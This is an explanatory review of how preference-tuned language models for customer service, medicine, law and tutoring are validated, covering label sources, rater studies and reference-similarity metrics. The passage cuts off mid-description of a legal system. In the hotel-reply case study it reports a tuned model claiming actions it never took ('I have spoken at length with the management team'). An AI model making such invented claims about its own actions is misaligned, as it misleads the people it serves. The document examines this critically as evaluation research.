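# How Preference-Tuned Models in Customer Service, Medicine, Law and Education Are Validated

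## What these papers train and what they claim

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers so that it produces answers like the preferred ones. It became widely known through general-purpose chatbots, and researchers have since applied it to work in particular occupations, including answering customer complaints, advising patients and caregivers, writing radiology reports, analysing legal cases and tutoring in mathematics. The papers broadly share a design in which researchers take an existing model, build a set of comparisons suited to the occupation, train the model on them, and report that the new model is better aligned with customers, patients, clients or students. The meaning of that claim depends on who or what compared the answers and on what the researchers measured after training.

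### Imitation, then comparison

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), researchers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate those answers by making them more probable. Ten thousand courteous replies show what a good reply looks like, but without poor replies for comparison, they don't show which features make it better.

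Preference tuning adds comparisons between answers, in the form of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked the model's outputs. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output a contractor would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with high predicted scores.

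Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model, and applied researchers in all four fields have adopted it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can learn from the pairs directly, by minimising one quantity, the DPO loss:

$$\text{DPO loss} = \text{average over all pairs of}\;\; -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

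In words:

- $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") answer to a prompt and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, given the prompt. Research papers usually write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with $x$ for the prompt and $\theta$ for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.
- $q(y)$, in most papers $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the probability of the same answer under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model.
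- The logarithm of the ratio between the two is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less so.
- $\beta$ is a positive number, set by the researchers, that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The minus sign makes a low value the good outcome.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training then doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of the rejected answer, the loss for that pair falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1 and to 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5. With a small $\beta$, the model can therefore reduce its loss more by moving further from the reference model. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training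 LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, chose 0.1 to let their mathematics tutor do this, and they give 0.5 as a common value. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability drops faster. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant designed to prevent this.

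The formula also has no term for who picked the winner, or why. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice in which every answer has a hidden score. The larger the difference between two answers' scores, the more likely people are to pick the higher-scoring one. The formula can be computed equally well from labels that no person gave. In one of the team's experiments, on film reviews, an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the labels because they wanted a test in which they knew the true score.

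### One complaint through the pipeline

In an invented example, an online furniture shop wants a model to draft replies to complaints. A customer writes that a wardrobe arrived with a cracked door, the shop has twice promised a replacement that never came, and nobody answers the phone.

The shop has thousands of old complaints on file with the replies its staff sent, and SFT on these produces a model that sounds like the staff. It can also teach the model to make up explanations, because a staff reply may include facts that aren't in the complaint, such as that the courier lost the parcel. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, attribute invented facts in replies to hotel reviews to this missing information. They extract the missing facts from the manager's reply and add them to the prompt during training.

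Next the team needs two answers to the wardrobe complaint. Answer A apologises for both missed deliveries, offers a refund or a new door by Friday, and gives the name and number of an employee. Answer B thanks the customer for the feedback and links to the returns page. The team labels A "preferred" and does the same for thousands of other complaints. For models that read images as well as text, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* that the usual number is 5,000 to 17,000 pairs. DPO then starts from the SFT model, keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference, and raises the probability of A relative to B.

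Nobody can tell from the label which difference between A and B made A the winner. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem attribution ambiguity. A is more specific, longer, warmer and more expensive for the shop. Training may reinforce any of these differences, including a tendency to promise delivery by Friday.

The team tests the SFT model and the tuned model on complaints that were not used in training. It can compare their replies automatically, by measuring how closely each resembles the one the staff sent or by having another language model pick the better one. It can also pay people to pick, ask the customers who complained, or, if a shop is willing to try the system on its customers, send the replies out and see whether the complaints end.

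### Where the pairs come from

In the wardrobe example, A's label is given. Applied researchers have to decide how to assign labels, and they do it in at least four ways. The studies named here are not a representative sample, so they show that each practice exists but not how common it is.

The most literal way to collect professionals' preferences is to have them choose between responses. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb's customer-support staff compared pairs of responses during live work, so each label records a choice that a working professional made with both texts in view.

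Such decisions take up experts' time. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* that medical researchers therefore commonly reuse the answer from SFT as the preferred one. Kim and colleagues list the methods for producing a worse answer to pair with it: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites the stored answer with false details, or the medical model answers from a copy of the image overlaid with random noise. Wang and Ge treat hotel managers' published replies as preferred, after filtering out poor ones, and have GPT-4 write the rejected replies under rules drawn from research on service complaints. For example, if a guest complains mainly of slow or inflexible procedures, the rejected reply must contain more emotional cues (such as an apology) than rational ones (such as an explanation or redress).

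*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) instead uses the doctor's original reply as the rejected answer and a more soothing version of it as the preferred one. Either choice may be sensible for its purpose, but in both designs the researchers used a rule to decide which text was preferred. Wang and Ge did have people assess the quality of the generated replies, which tests the rule but doesn't supply the preference labels.

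Other researchers prompt a model to write both the preferred and the rejected answer. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) had one model answer caregivers' questions about dementia twice. For the preferred answer, they asked for simple terms, a friendly and sympathetic tone, no prescribing and about 100 tokens. For the rejected answer, they asked for complex terms, a rude and cold tone, prescriptions and about 200 tokens. The two answers therefore differ in at least four ways, and few real advisers would write the rejected one.

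The remaining way is to generate several candidates and rank them by a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. Scarlatos and colleagues scored each candidate tutor remark using GPT-4o's rating against a teaching rubric and the probability, predicted by a model of students, that the student would answer the next question correctly. They rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the two numbers. They paired candidates only if their scores differed by more than 0.1, to keep near-ties out of the data. *LexReward* (2026) does something similar in law, using rubric scores to choose among five models' answers to each question. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes a procedure in which legal annotators write the rubrics, software or a model scores the answers, and a person checks each pair. Pairs are kept only if the person agrees with the automatic score.

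Papers sometimes describe data as "human preference" even when no human chose between two answers. The term dates from methods in which people did choose, and it has stayed in use as the labels changed. Umucu and colleagues call their machine-written answers "human preference pairs". A review for radiologists, *Decoding large language models for radiology*, explains DPO as learning from experts who compare outputs, but its example is a model trained on pairs that GPT-4 curated.

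Human judgment enters such data through a manager's reply, a researcher's instruction or a lawyer's rubric, rather than through a choice between two answers. A written rule can be inspected, and it may express a profession's standards better than a hurried choice would. But it cannot establish that a person who saw both answers would have picked the one labeled better.

### Recipient, operator and rater

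Even when people do choose, it matters which people. The recipient is the person the output should serve, such as the customer with the cracked wardrobe door, a patient, a caregiver, a client or a student. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system, or the employee who passes on its output. A rater scores or compares outputs for a study. Someone who is paid to imagine having bought the wardrobe is a rater, not a recipient. One person can hold different roles at different times. A doctor who edits a model's drafts at work is an operator, and becomes a rater by joining a study of those drafts.

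These people can want different things. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and could not see the context a prompt came from. They distinguished the contractors and researchers from the customers who build products on the model and from the end users of those products. They noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. The furniture shop has a similar conflict with its shoppers, since it saves money if they give up.

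Wang and Ge define their target as the customer's preference for one kind of response over another, but their preferred replies come from managers, who are operators. They argue that managers have strong commercial reasons to reply well, and they base their rules for rejected replies on studies of how responses to reviews affect later reviews. These are reasonable grounds for letting operators stand in for recipients, but this is still an assumption, which the shop could test by asking its customers.

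### Four levels of claim

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, which measures traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests of language models by splitting a test into a chain: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

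For the furniture shop, the phenomenon might be customer satisfaction, the task might be drafting replies to old complaints, and the metric might be a model judge's choice between two drafts. Either the task or the metric may fail to reflect satisfaction. For example, the old complaints may leave out the kinds that now arrive most often, or the judge may favour long replies whatever they contain.

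Suppose the team compares the tuned model with the SFT model on 200 unseen complaints. A model judge, using the same criteria that produced the training labels, picks the tuned model's reply for 140 of them, a win rate of 70%. The team could describe this result at any of four levels.

| Claim level | How the team might word the result | What the wording would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The output fits the training preferences | "The tuned model more often writes the kind of reply we labelled as preferred." | Unseen complaints, scored by the criteria behind the labels |
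| 2. Experts judge it better | "Customer-service professionals find the tuned model's replies better." | Professionals who compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them |
| 3. Recipients judge it better | "Customers prefer the tuned model's replies." | Customers who judge replies to their own complaints |
| 4. Recipients fare better | "The tuned model gets customers' problems solved." | Customers assigned at random to one model or the other, and a count of problems solved |

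Only the first sentence follows from the test. "The tuned model is better aligned with customers" could mean any of the four, because "aligned" doesn't specify who judged or what happened to the customer afterwards.

The levels rise in strength, but success at one does not guarantee success at another. Professionals may mark down a blunt reply that customers find refreshing. Students may like a tutor that gives them the answer but learn less from it. A customer whose wardrobe arrived with a cracked door may be delighted by a warm apology and a voucher even though the door has not been fixed.

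## What reviews of published evaluations have found

Several teams have reviewed published evaluations of language models, and their counts give some idea of how often researchers collect evidence for each of the four levels of claim. Most of the counts come from medicine. They cover language models in general, usually off-the-shelf ones, so they describe evaluation practices in the surrounding fields and only indirectly those in preference-tuning papers.

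### Exam questions, invented cases and real patients

In an early count, three reviewers sorted 519 healthcare studies that appeared between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% tested a model on data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as licensing-exam questions, short invented case histories and questions written by specialists. Medical knowledge was tested most often (44.5% of studies), compared with 19.5% for diagnosis and 17.7% for patient education. Almost all the studies measured accuracy, and 3.3% involved a conversation. The reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, with GPT-4 as a second reader, so they may have missed patient data that an abstract didn't mention.

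*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30.

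The increase from 5% to 23% may be partly real, but the two teams drew different samples and used different categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Poor reporting adds to the uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies of eye medicine, of which 24.1% used real patient data. Another 25.7% gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

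Chen and colleagues found that models did better than people in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would advise a patient who leaves out symptoms.

However, a study can use real patient data without asking any patient's opinion. A researcher can run a model on hospital records and let software score the output, just as the furniture shop can test its model on real complaints without contacting anyone who complained. The share of studies with patient data therefore gives some indication of how realistic the tasks were, but not of who judged the answers.

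### Who judges the answers

For that, the most detailed figures come from reviews restricted to studies with human raters. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, examined 142 such studies from January 2018 to February 2024, all of them peer-reviewed and listed in the medical database PubMed. They used the results to design QUEST, a framework for human evaluation that covers the quality of information, understanding and reasoning, style, safety, and trust. In the four most common applications, the typical study was small:

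| Application | Median number of raters | Median number of outputs rated |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 2 | 22 |
| Medical examinations and education | 3 | 50 |
| Patient education | 4 | 48 |
| Answering patients' questions | 3 | 50 |

Studies of clinical decision support (helping clinicians with diagnosis and treatment) had the lowest median number of raters of any application, although mistakes there carry a high risk. Tam and colleagues suggest that such work needs better-qualified raters, who are harder to recruit. The averages are higher than the medians (4 raters and 89 outputs for decision support) because a few large studies raise them.

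Twenty-two outputs are usually too few to show which of two models is better. Suppose the furniture shop had compared its two models on 22 complaints and the tuned model had won 15, or 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate would run from about 47% to 84%, so the two models might be equally good. With 140 wins out of 200, the interval would run from about 63% to 76%.

Rating more outputs doesn't remove bias if the raters know which answer they are expected to prefer. Of the same 142 studies, 41 reported that raters were blind to the source of an answer, 20 reported that they were not, and 80 gave no information. Few studies checked inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters judge the same item alike beyond what chance would produce. Tam and colleagues list five studies that used Cohen's kappa and three that used the intraclass correlation coefficient, both common measures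 of agreement.

Many researchers also did the judging themselves. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies retrieved in October 2023. In 89 (65%), the investigators judged the chatbot's advice without reference to any outside source. Only 21 studies measured the advice against clinical guidelines, most of them only in part, and 16 studies mentioned blinding. When investigators rely on their own judgment, a reported accuracy of 90% means that they agreed with the chatbot 90% of the time. Even if they are excellent doctors, a reader cannot separate the chatbot's errors from the investigators' own views.

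Newer studies still rely mostly on clinicians as judges. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, searched for work up to July 2025 and included 71 studies in which people rated a model's answers. In 51 of them, the raters were all clinicians from a single specialty. Nine panels combined clinicians with others, including researchers, students, patients and caregivers, so the number with a patient may be lower. Yang and colleagues could classify the make-up of 68 panels, and 47 of those had five members or fewer.

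Yang and colleagues also noticed that raters were not always well placed to judge the qualities they rated. In some studies, clinicians scored how comprehensible or empathetic an answer was, or how well it suited patients, but a clinician can only make an informed guess about a patient's reaction. Reporting these scores as "patient-friendliness" turns a claim at the second level (experts judge the output better) into one at the third (recipients judge it better) without new evidence. Definitions also varied between studies, so "usefulness" was sometimes closer to relevance, sometimes to completeness and sometimes to clarity.

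Evaluators can recruit larger groups of recipients. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 studies of AI-written information for patients. Thirteen relied on small expert panels, typically of two to five people, but one involved 258 patients.

These medical reviews cover some of the same papers. For example, Tam and colleagues and Huo and colleagues both include a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers on Reddit. The reviews' agreement that blinding is scarce is therefore weaker evidence than if they had examined separate sets of papers.

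### How often people take part as more than raters

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) examined how people were involved in 286 peer-reviewed articles from 2023 to July 2025. In 149 articles (52%), people were participants, meaning that researchers measured their attitudes, behaviour or results. In 85 (30%), people served only as raters or as a source of comparison material. The remaining 52 (18%) involved no people.

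The 52% of studies that had participants can't be read as the share that asked recipients, so it isn't directly comparable with the much smaller share, nine of 71 studies, that used mixed panels. The participants included doctors and students using chatbots for their own work, and much of the research consisted of surveys about attitudes to chatbots. On the other hand, some of the people who served only as raters may have been patients. Nearly half of the studies with participants had fewer than 100 of them.

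The same team recorded how close each article came to actual use, and an article could count under more than one heading:

- 184 articles (64.3%) evaluated the chatbot's outputs, typically in response to prompts or cases that researchers had written.
- 127 (44.4%) collected people's own reports of their attitudes or use.
- 45 (15.7%) had people interact with a chatbot as the researchers directed.
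- 7 (2.4%) documented use that happened without researchers directing it, through logs, records or observation.

For the furniture shop, the first kind of evidence would be a score for draft replies, and the last would be a record of what happened when customers received them. The difference matters most for work like the shop's. Fourteen articles dealt with communication between health professionals and patients, such as drafting replies to patients' questions, and 11 of those evaluated outputs. Some model-written replies scored high on empathy but agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm, so a study that measured only empathy would have counted them as a success.

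### What benchmarks measure, and how

Machine-learning researchers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts made the final selection and coded the articles.

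Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored responses at least partly by exact matching with a stored answer, while 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for arithmetic, where there is one right number, but the wardrobe complaint has many good replies. Researchers who tune models to write such replies must therefore use model judges, human ratings or scores for partial resemblance to a stored answer.

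No evidence was given for 46.6% of the benchmarks that they measured what they were supposed to measure. For the other 53.4%, even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. Only 16.0% of all the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they measured, but Bean and colleagues judged almost half of those definitions to be contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks of alignment, which made up 8.1% of the total and covered qualities such as harmlessness. The meaning of "aligned with customers" is also open to dispute. However many complaints a test contains, it can't have high construct validity for a quality that its designers haven't clearly defined.

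These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that two experts coded, their average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also excludes benchmarks from specialised journals and from companies that publish without peer review, so it may miss many tests of medical, legal or customer-service models.

Where stored answers are free text, researchers often use automatic similarity scores. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a review of models applied to electronic health records, counted 35 different text metrics. Only three of the reviewed studies tested whether such scores correlated with more traditional forms of evaluation, and none of the metrics correlated with human judgment. Three studies are too few to show that the metrics are unreliable in general, but the small number suggests that most researchers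 in this area assumed the correlation without testing it.

### How far the counts reach tuned models

Several of the medical reviewers excluded the kind of paper in which preference tuning would appear. Yang and colleagues read 254 reports in full, rejected 105 for focusing on choosing or optimising a model and 33 for focusing on technical development, and kept 71 studies. Wang and colleagues also excluded purely technical articles. In their review, 93.4% of the articles examined general-purpose models, and only 15 studied a system built or adapted for a particular health task or group of users.

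Preference-tuning papers could be better or worse than the papers in these samples. Researchers who tune a model also have the untuned version, so they can isolate the effect of training, which someone testing ChatGPT from outside can't do. But they can also score the tuned model by the same rule that produced its training labels, which outside testers aren't tempted to do. The medical counts don't show which tendency is stronger.

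In law, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation methods rather than counting them. It covers tests built on legal examinations, predictions of court judgments and written tasks. For written tasks, researchers commonly compare the output with a reference answer, ask human assessors, or use a model judge. One Chinese competition used a model to score legal consultations for coherence, relevance and correct citation of the law. For legal reasoning, experts write detailed rubrics, which are hard to extend to large datasets. Hu and colleagues warn that members of the public often can't check legal advice. Client satisfaction is therefore an incomplete test of the advice, though a lawyer's score still doesn't measure whether the client understood it.

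None of these reviews covers customer service, so their counts can't show whether it would be unusual for a team like the furniture shop's never to ask a customer.

In education, one team did count training as a separate item. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 papers on conversational tutors, mainly from 2022 to August 2026. They looked for parts of a process in which a tutor works out what a student knows, chooses how to help, and affects what the student does next:

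| What the paper contains | Papers (of 88) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation of teaching quality | 77 | 87.5% |
| A later outcome for the learner or the task | 34 | 38.6% |
| An explicit model of what the student knows | 20 | 22.7% |
| Training specific to tutoring | 15 | 17.0% |
| Simulated students | 14 | 15.9% |

The 15 papers with tutoring-specific training are the closest any of these reviews comes to a count of preference-tuned models, but that category also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Adak and colleagues caution that the percentages describe only the papers they collected. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how many of the 15 papers are also among the 34 with a later outcome.

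The category containing those 34 papers includes success at a task, so not all of them demonstrate learning. A student who finishes an exercise with a tutor's help may be unable to do the next one alone. Adak and colleagues therefore rank evidence of learning and its transfer to new problems above evidence of the student's later behaviour, which they rank above the quality of a single response. They found that evidence of learning in real students was much scarcer than evaluations of teaching quality, and that evidence of transfer or of what students remembered later was scarcest.

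## Similarity to a reference answer

The cheapest way to test free-text answers is to compare each one with a reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct. Software makes the comparison, so a team can score thousands of outputs without paying a rater and can repeat the test whenever it changes the model. The reference may be a hotel manager's actual reply or an answer that a lawyer wrote or approved. A high score means that the model's answer resembles the reference. It is also evidence of quality if the reference is good and there are few other good ways to answer.

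### How the scores work

ROUGE, designed for summaries, and BLEU, designed for machine translation, count the words that an output shares with the reference. The simplest version of ROUGE, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and precision (P) is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. Papers often combine the two into F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

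Suppose a pharmacist's reference answer is "It is unsafe to take these tablets during your pregnancy". One model writes "Avoid these tablets while pregnant; they could harm the baby". Both sentences have ten words and they share two ("these" and "tablets"), so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.20. Another model writes "It is safe to take these tablets during your pregnancy". This sentence shares nine words with the reference and scores 0.90 on all three measures, although it could lead a patient to harm her baby.

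Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score as the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) notes that BLEU also has a brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well by writing only a few safe words. For the dangerous sentence, the four precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7, so their geometric mean is the fourth root of 1/4, or 0.71.

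| Score | "Avoid these tablets…" (correct) | "It is safe to take…" (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.71 |

BERTScore is an attempt to give credit for paraphrases. A language model such as BERT first turns every token of both texts into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. The software then looks for the closest match to each token in the other text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the reference has $m$ tokens with vectors $r_i$ and the output has $n$ tokens with vectors $o_j$, then:

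$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i, o_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(r_i, o_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore compares tokens by their vectors, so "pregnant" can match "pregnancy" and the correct paraphrase scores higher than it would if words had to match exactly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, BERTScore agrees with human judgment better than BLEU and ROUGE do, particularly for paraphrases. But "safe" and "unsafe" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may also be close. That word is also only one token in ten, so an answer that gets it wrong may still score well.

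*MedMeta* (2026) tested this weakness directly. Six models wrote conclusions for medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, using either the correct sources or negated ones. Four of the six had a slightly higher average BERTScore with the negated sources, and every average in the experiment fell between 0.830 and 0.855. In law, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compared several metrics with human judgments of whether a simplified legal sentence kept its meaning. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with those judgments, but it was higher than the human score in 82% of cases. A metric that is too generous is worse here than one that is too strict, because it lets bad simplifications through.

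Embedding similarity represents each whole text as one vector, then takes the cosine between the two. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, used it to compare a general chatbot before and after DPO on 100 questions, most of them factual. The average was 0.960 for both versions, while ROUGE-1 F1 fell from 0.304 to 0.228 after tuning. The equal averages don't show that the two versions differed in whether they answered some questions. For example, one question asked which government department the Met Office, the UK's weather service, joined in July 2011. The tuned model named a department, while the untuned model described the service's founding and duties without naming one.

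### Hotel replies that beat their references

Wang and Ge aim to match customers' preferences, but they use hotel managers' replies as the preferred answers in training and managers' replies to other reviews as the references in testing. A high similarity score can therefore show that the model learned to write like a manager, which is a first-level claim (the output fits the training preferences).

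The data came from 500,000 reviews and replies on the travel site TripAdvisor. For training, Wang and Ge selected 1,000 negative reviews, favouring those with long replies, and 200 positive ones. They used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to remove poor replies, but some hostile ones remained. In one, a hostel manager calls a guest "incredibly rude and inconsiderate". Wang and Ge describe the filter as a step in building the training data and don't mention applying it to the test replies, so some of the references may be hostile too.

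They tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested it on 2,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews. These are some of the BERTScore F1 results:

| System | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ge's full method | 0.2087 | 0.3864 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 0.1784 | 0.2850 |
| Standard DPO with the same pairs | 0.1646 | 0.2825 |
| Llama 2 without tuning | 0.1538 | 0.2365 |
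| SFT only | 0.1091 | 0.2832 |

On negative reviews, the lead over GPT-4 is 17.0%, but that percentage is meaningful only on the chosen scale. Even unrelated texts get a high raw BERTScore, so Wang and Ge follow a common practice of subtracting $b$, the typical score for unrelated texts, and dividing by $1-b$. If $b$ were 0.83, for example, the raw scores would be about 0.865 and 0.860, and the lead would be 0.6%, though the ranking would stay the same.

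The tuned model had no unfair access to the references that could explain its lead. Its training prompts included facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the manager's reply, which serves as the reference, but Wang and Ge left such facts out of the test prompts. They gave GPT-4 the same short instruction to act as a hotel manager and answer the review, adding only that it should write a single paragraph. Another system in the comparison looked up facts about the hotel before replying, but it could draw only on facts from the training data.

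It did have 1,200 examples of how managers write, whereas GPT-4 had none, so part of its lead may reflect the managers' style. Wang and Ge could have tested this by showing GPT-4 a few of the training replies. Leaving out the facts also limits how closely an honest reply can match the reference. In one reply from the dataset, a motel manager mentions that the suite has two smoke alarms and that all the cheaper rooms were taken. A model that sees only the review can't know either fact, so it could match this part of the reference only by guessing.

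Wang and Ge also ran a rater study, and its results cast doubt on using managers' replies as a standard. Three raters with experience of staying in hotels compared replies to 200 negative reviews, with the replies unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the tuned model's reply to GPT-4's in 71.8% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4's in 7.2%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred the model's replies to the managers' own, by a somewhat smaller margin. On 50 positive reviews, they chose the model over the managers by 50.0% to 38.7%.

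An exact copy of the manager's reply would get the highest possible BERTScore, but these raters would often have preferred the model's reply. Similarity to the managers' replies therefore can't measure quality once a model writes about as well as the managers. It may still separate terrible replies from passable ones.

The size of the lead is also misleading. On positive reviews, the tuned model's BERTScore was 35.6% higher than GPT-4's, about twice the lead on negative reviews. But the raters were much less decisive. They preferred the tuned model in 32.0% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 22.7%, with 45.3% ties. Nearly all of the gain in similarity came from precision, which was 0.454 compared with GPT-4's 0.255, while recall was almost the same. We would expect this if the model had learned to leave out what managers usually leave out. When a guest praised the staff, the gardens and the view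 over the marina, GPT-4 mentioned all three. The tuned model wrote three stock sentences that would suit almost any happy guest, which is the recommended kind of reply to such a review under the theory behind the training pairs.

The rater study is better evidence than the BERTScores, because people compared the replies directly without knowing the source of each one. Wang and Ge repeated the study on 100 negative reviews from after July 2024 that no manager had answered, and the tuned model won again. The raters were reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 on every question. Alpha measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, not how often they reach the same verdict.

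However, Wang and Ge used justice theory in both the training and the test. The theory divides complaints into those about unfair outcomes, unfair procedures and unfair personal treatment. They used it to construct the rejected replies, then asked raters how well each reply dealt with each kind of unfairness and which reply was better overall. The questions directed raters to qualities that the researchers had trained for, and customers may care about others. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the tuned model often didn't follow the theory. When complaints were mainly about procedures, only 22.1% of its replies had the recommended balance of rational and emotional content, compared with 2.0% of GPT-4's.

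The raters also had no way to check what the replies claimed. In one example, the tuned model writes "I have spoken at length with the management team", which no model in this experiment had done. A rater may find the sentence reassuring, but it would mislead the guest who complained. Three annotators looked for invented facts in the tuned model's replies to 40 negative reviews and found an average of only 0.067 per reply. Either such claims are rare or the annotators didn't count them as facts. The training may encourage them. When Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract facts from managers' replies, they told it to exclude any action that the manager took to deal with the complaint. The tuned model therefore learned from replies that reported actions missing from its prompts.

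Wang and Ge conclude that their method can "significantly enhance user satisfaction". This claim is at the third level (recipients judge the output better) or even the fourth (recipients fare better), but Wang and Ge didn't ask any of the guests who wrote the reviews. People who have stayed in hotels may be better stand-ins for guests than managers are, but they hadn't slept in the room with the broken air conditioning and weren't waiting for a refund. Wang and Ge propose field experiments as future work.

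### Legal references that needed correcting

In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 500 reference answers for legal consultations in LawBench, a widely used test of Chinese legal knowledge, and judged that 340 contained legal or factual errors. One reference discussed a payment default when the question was about recovering a property. Another wrongly stated that every owner must sign a property-service contract. A model that repeated these mistakes would have scored higher than one that got the law right.

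The team needed the test for JurisMA, a system that answers legal questions from the public. It runs on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that they tuned with DPO on their own dataset, JurisCQAD, which contains more than 43,000 questions from Chinese legal forums. Each question has a preferred answer that experts approved and a rejected one that a language model wrote. The team instructed that model to write fluent, professional text with a mild flaw, such as a wrong legal reference or a gap in the reasoning, so the two answers are harder to tell apart than a polite reply and a rude one.

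JurisMA answers a question by giving copies of the tuned model different jobs. One lists the people, events and legal issues, and another drafts an answer. A "manager" then checks whether the draft needs better wording or more legal support, and calls on other copies to provide it. After at most five rounds, a final copy rewrites the answer and sets out the law behind it.

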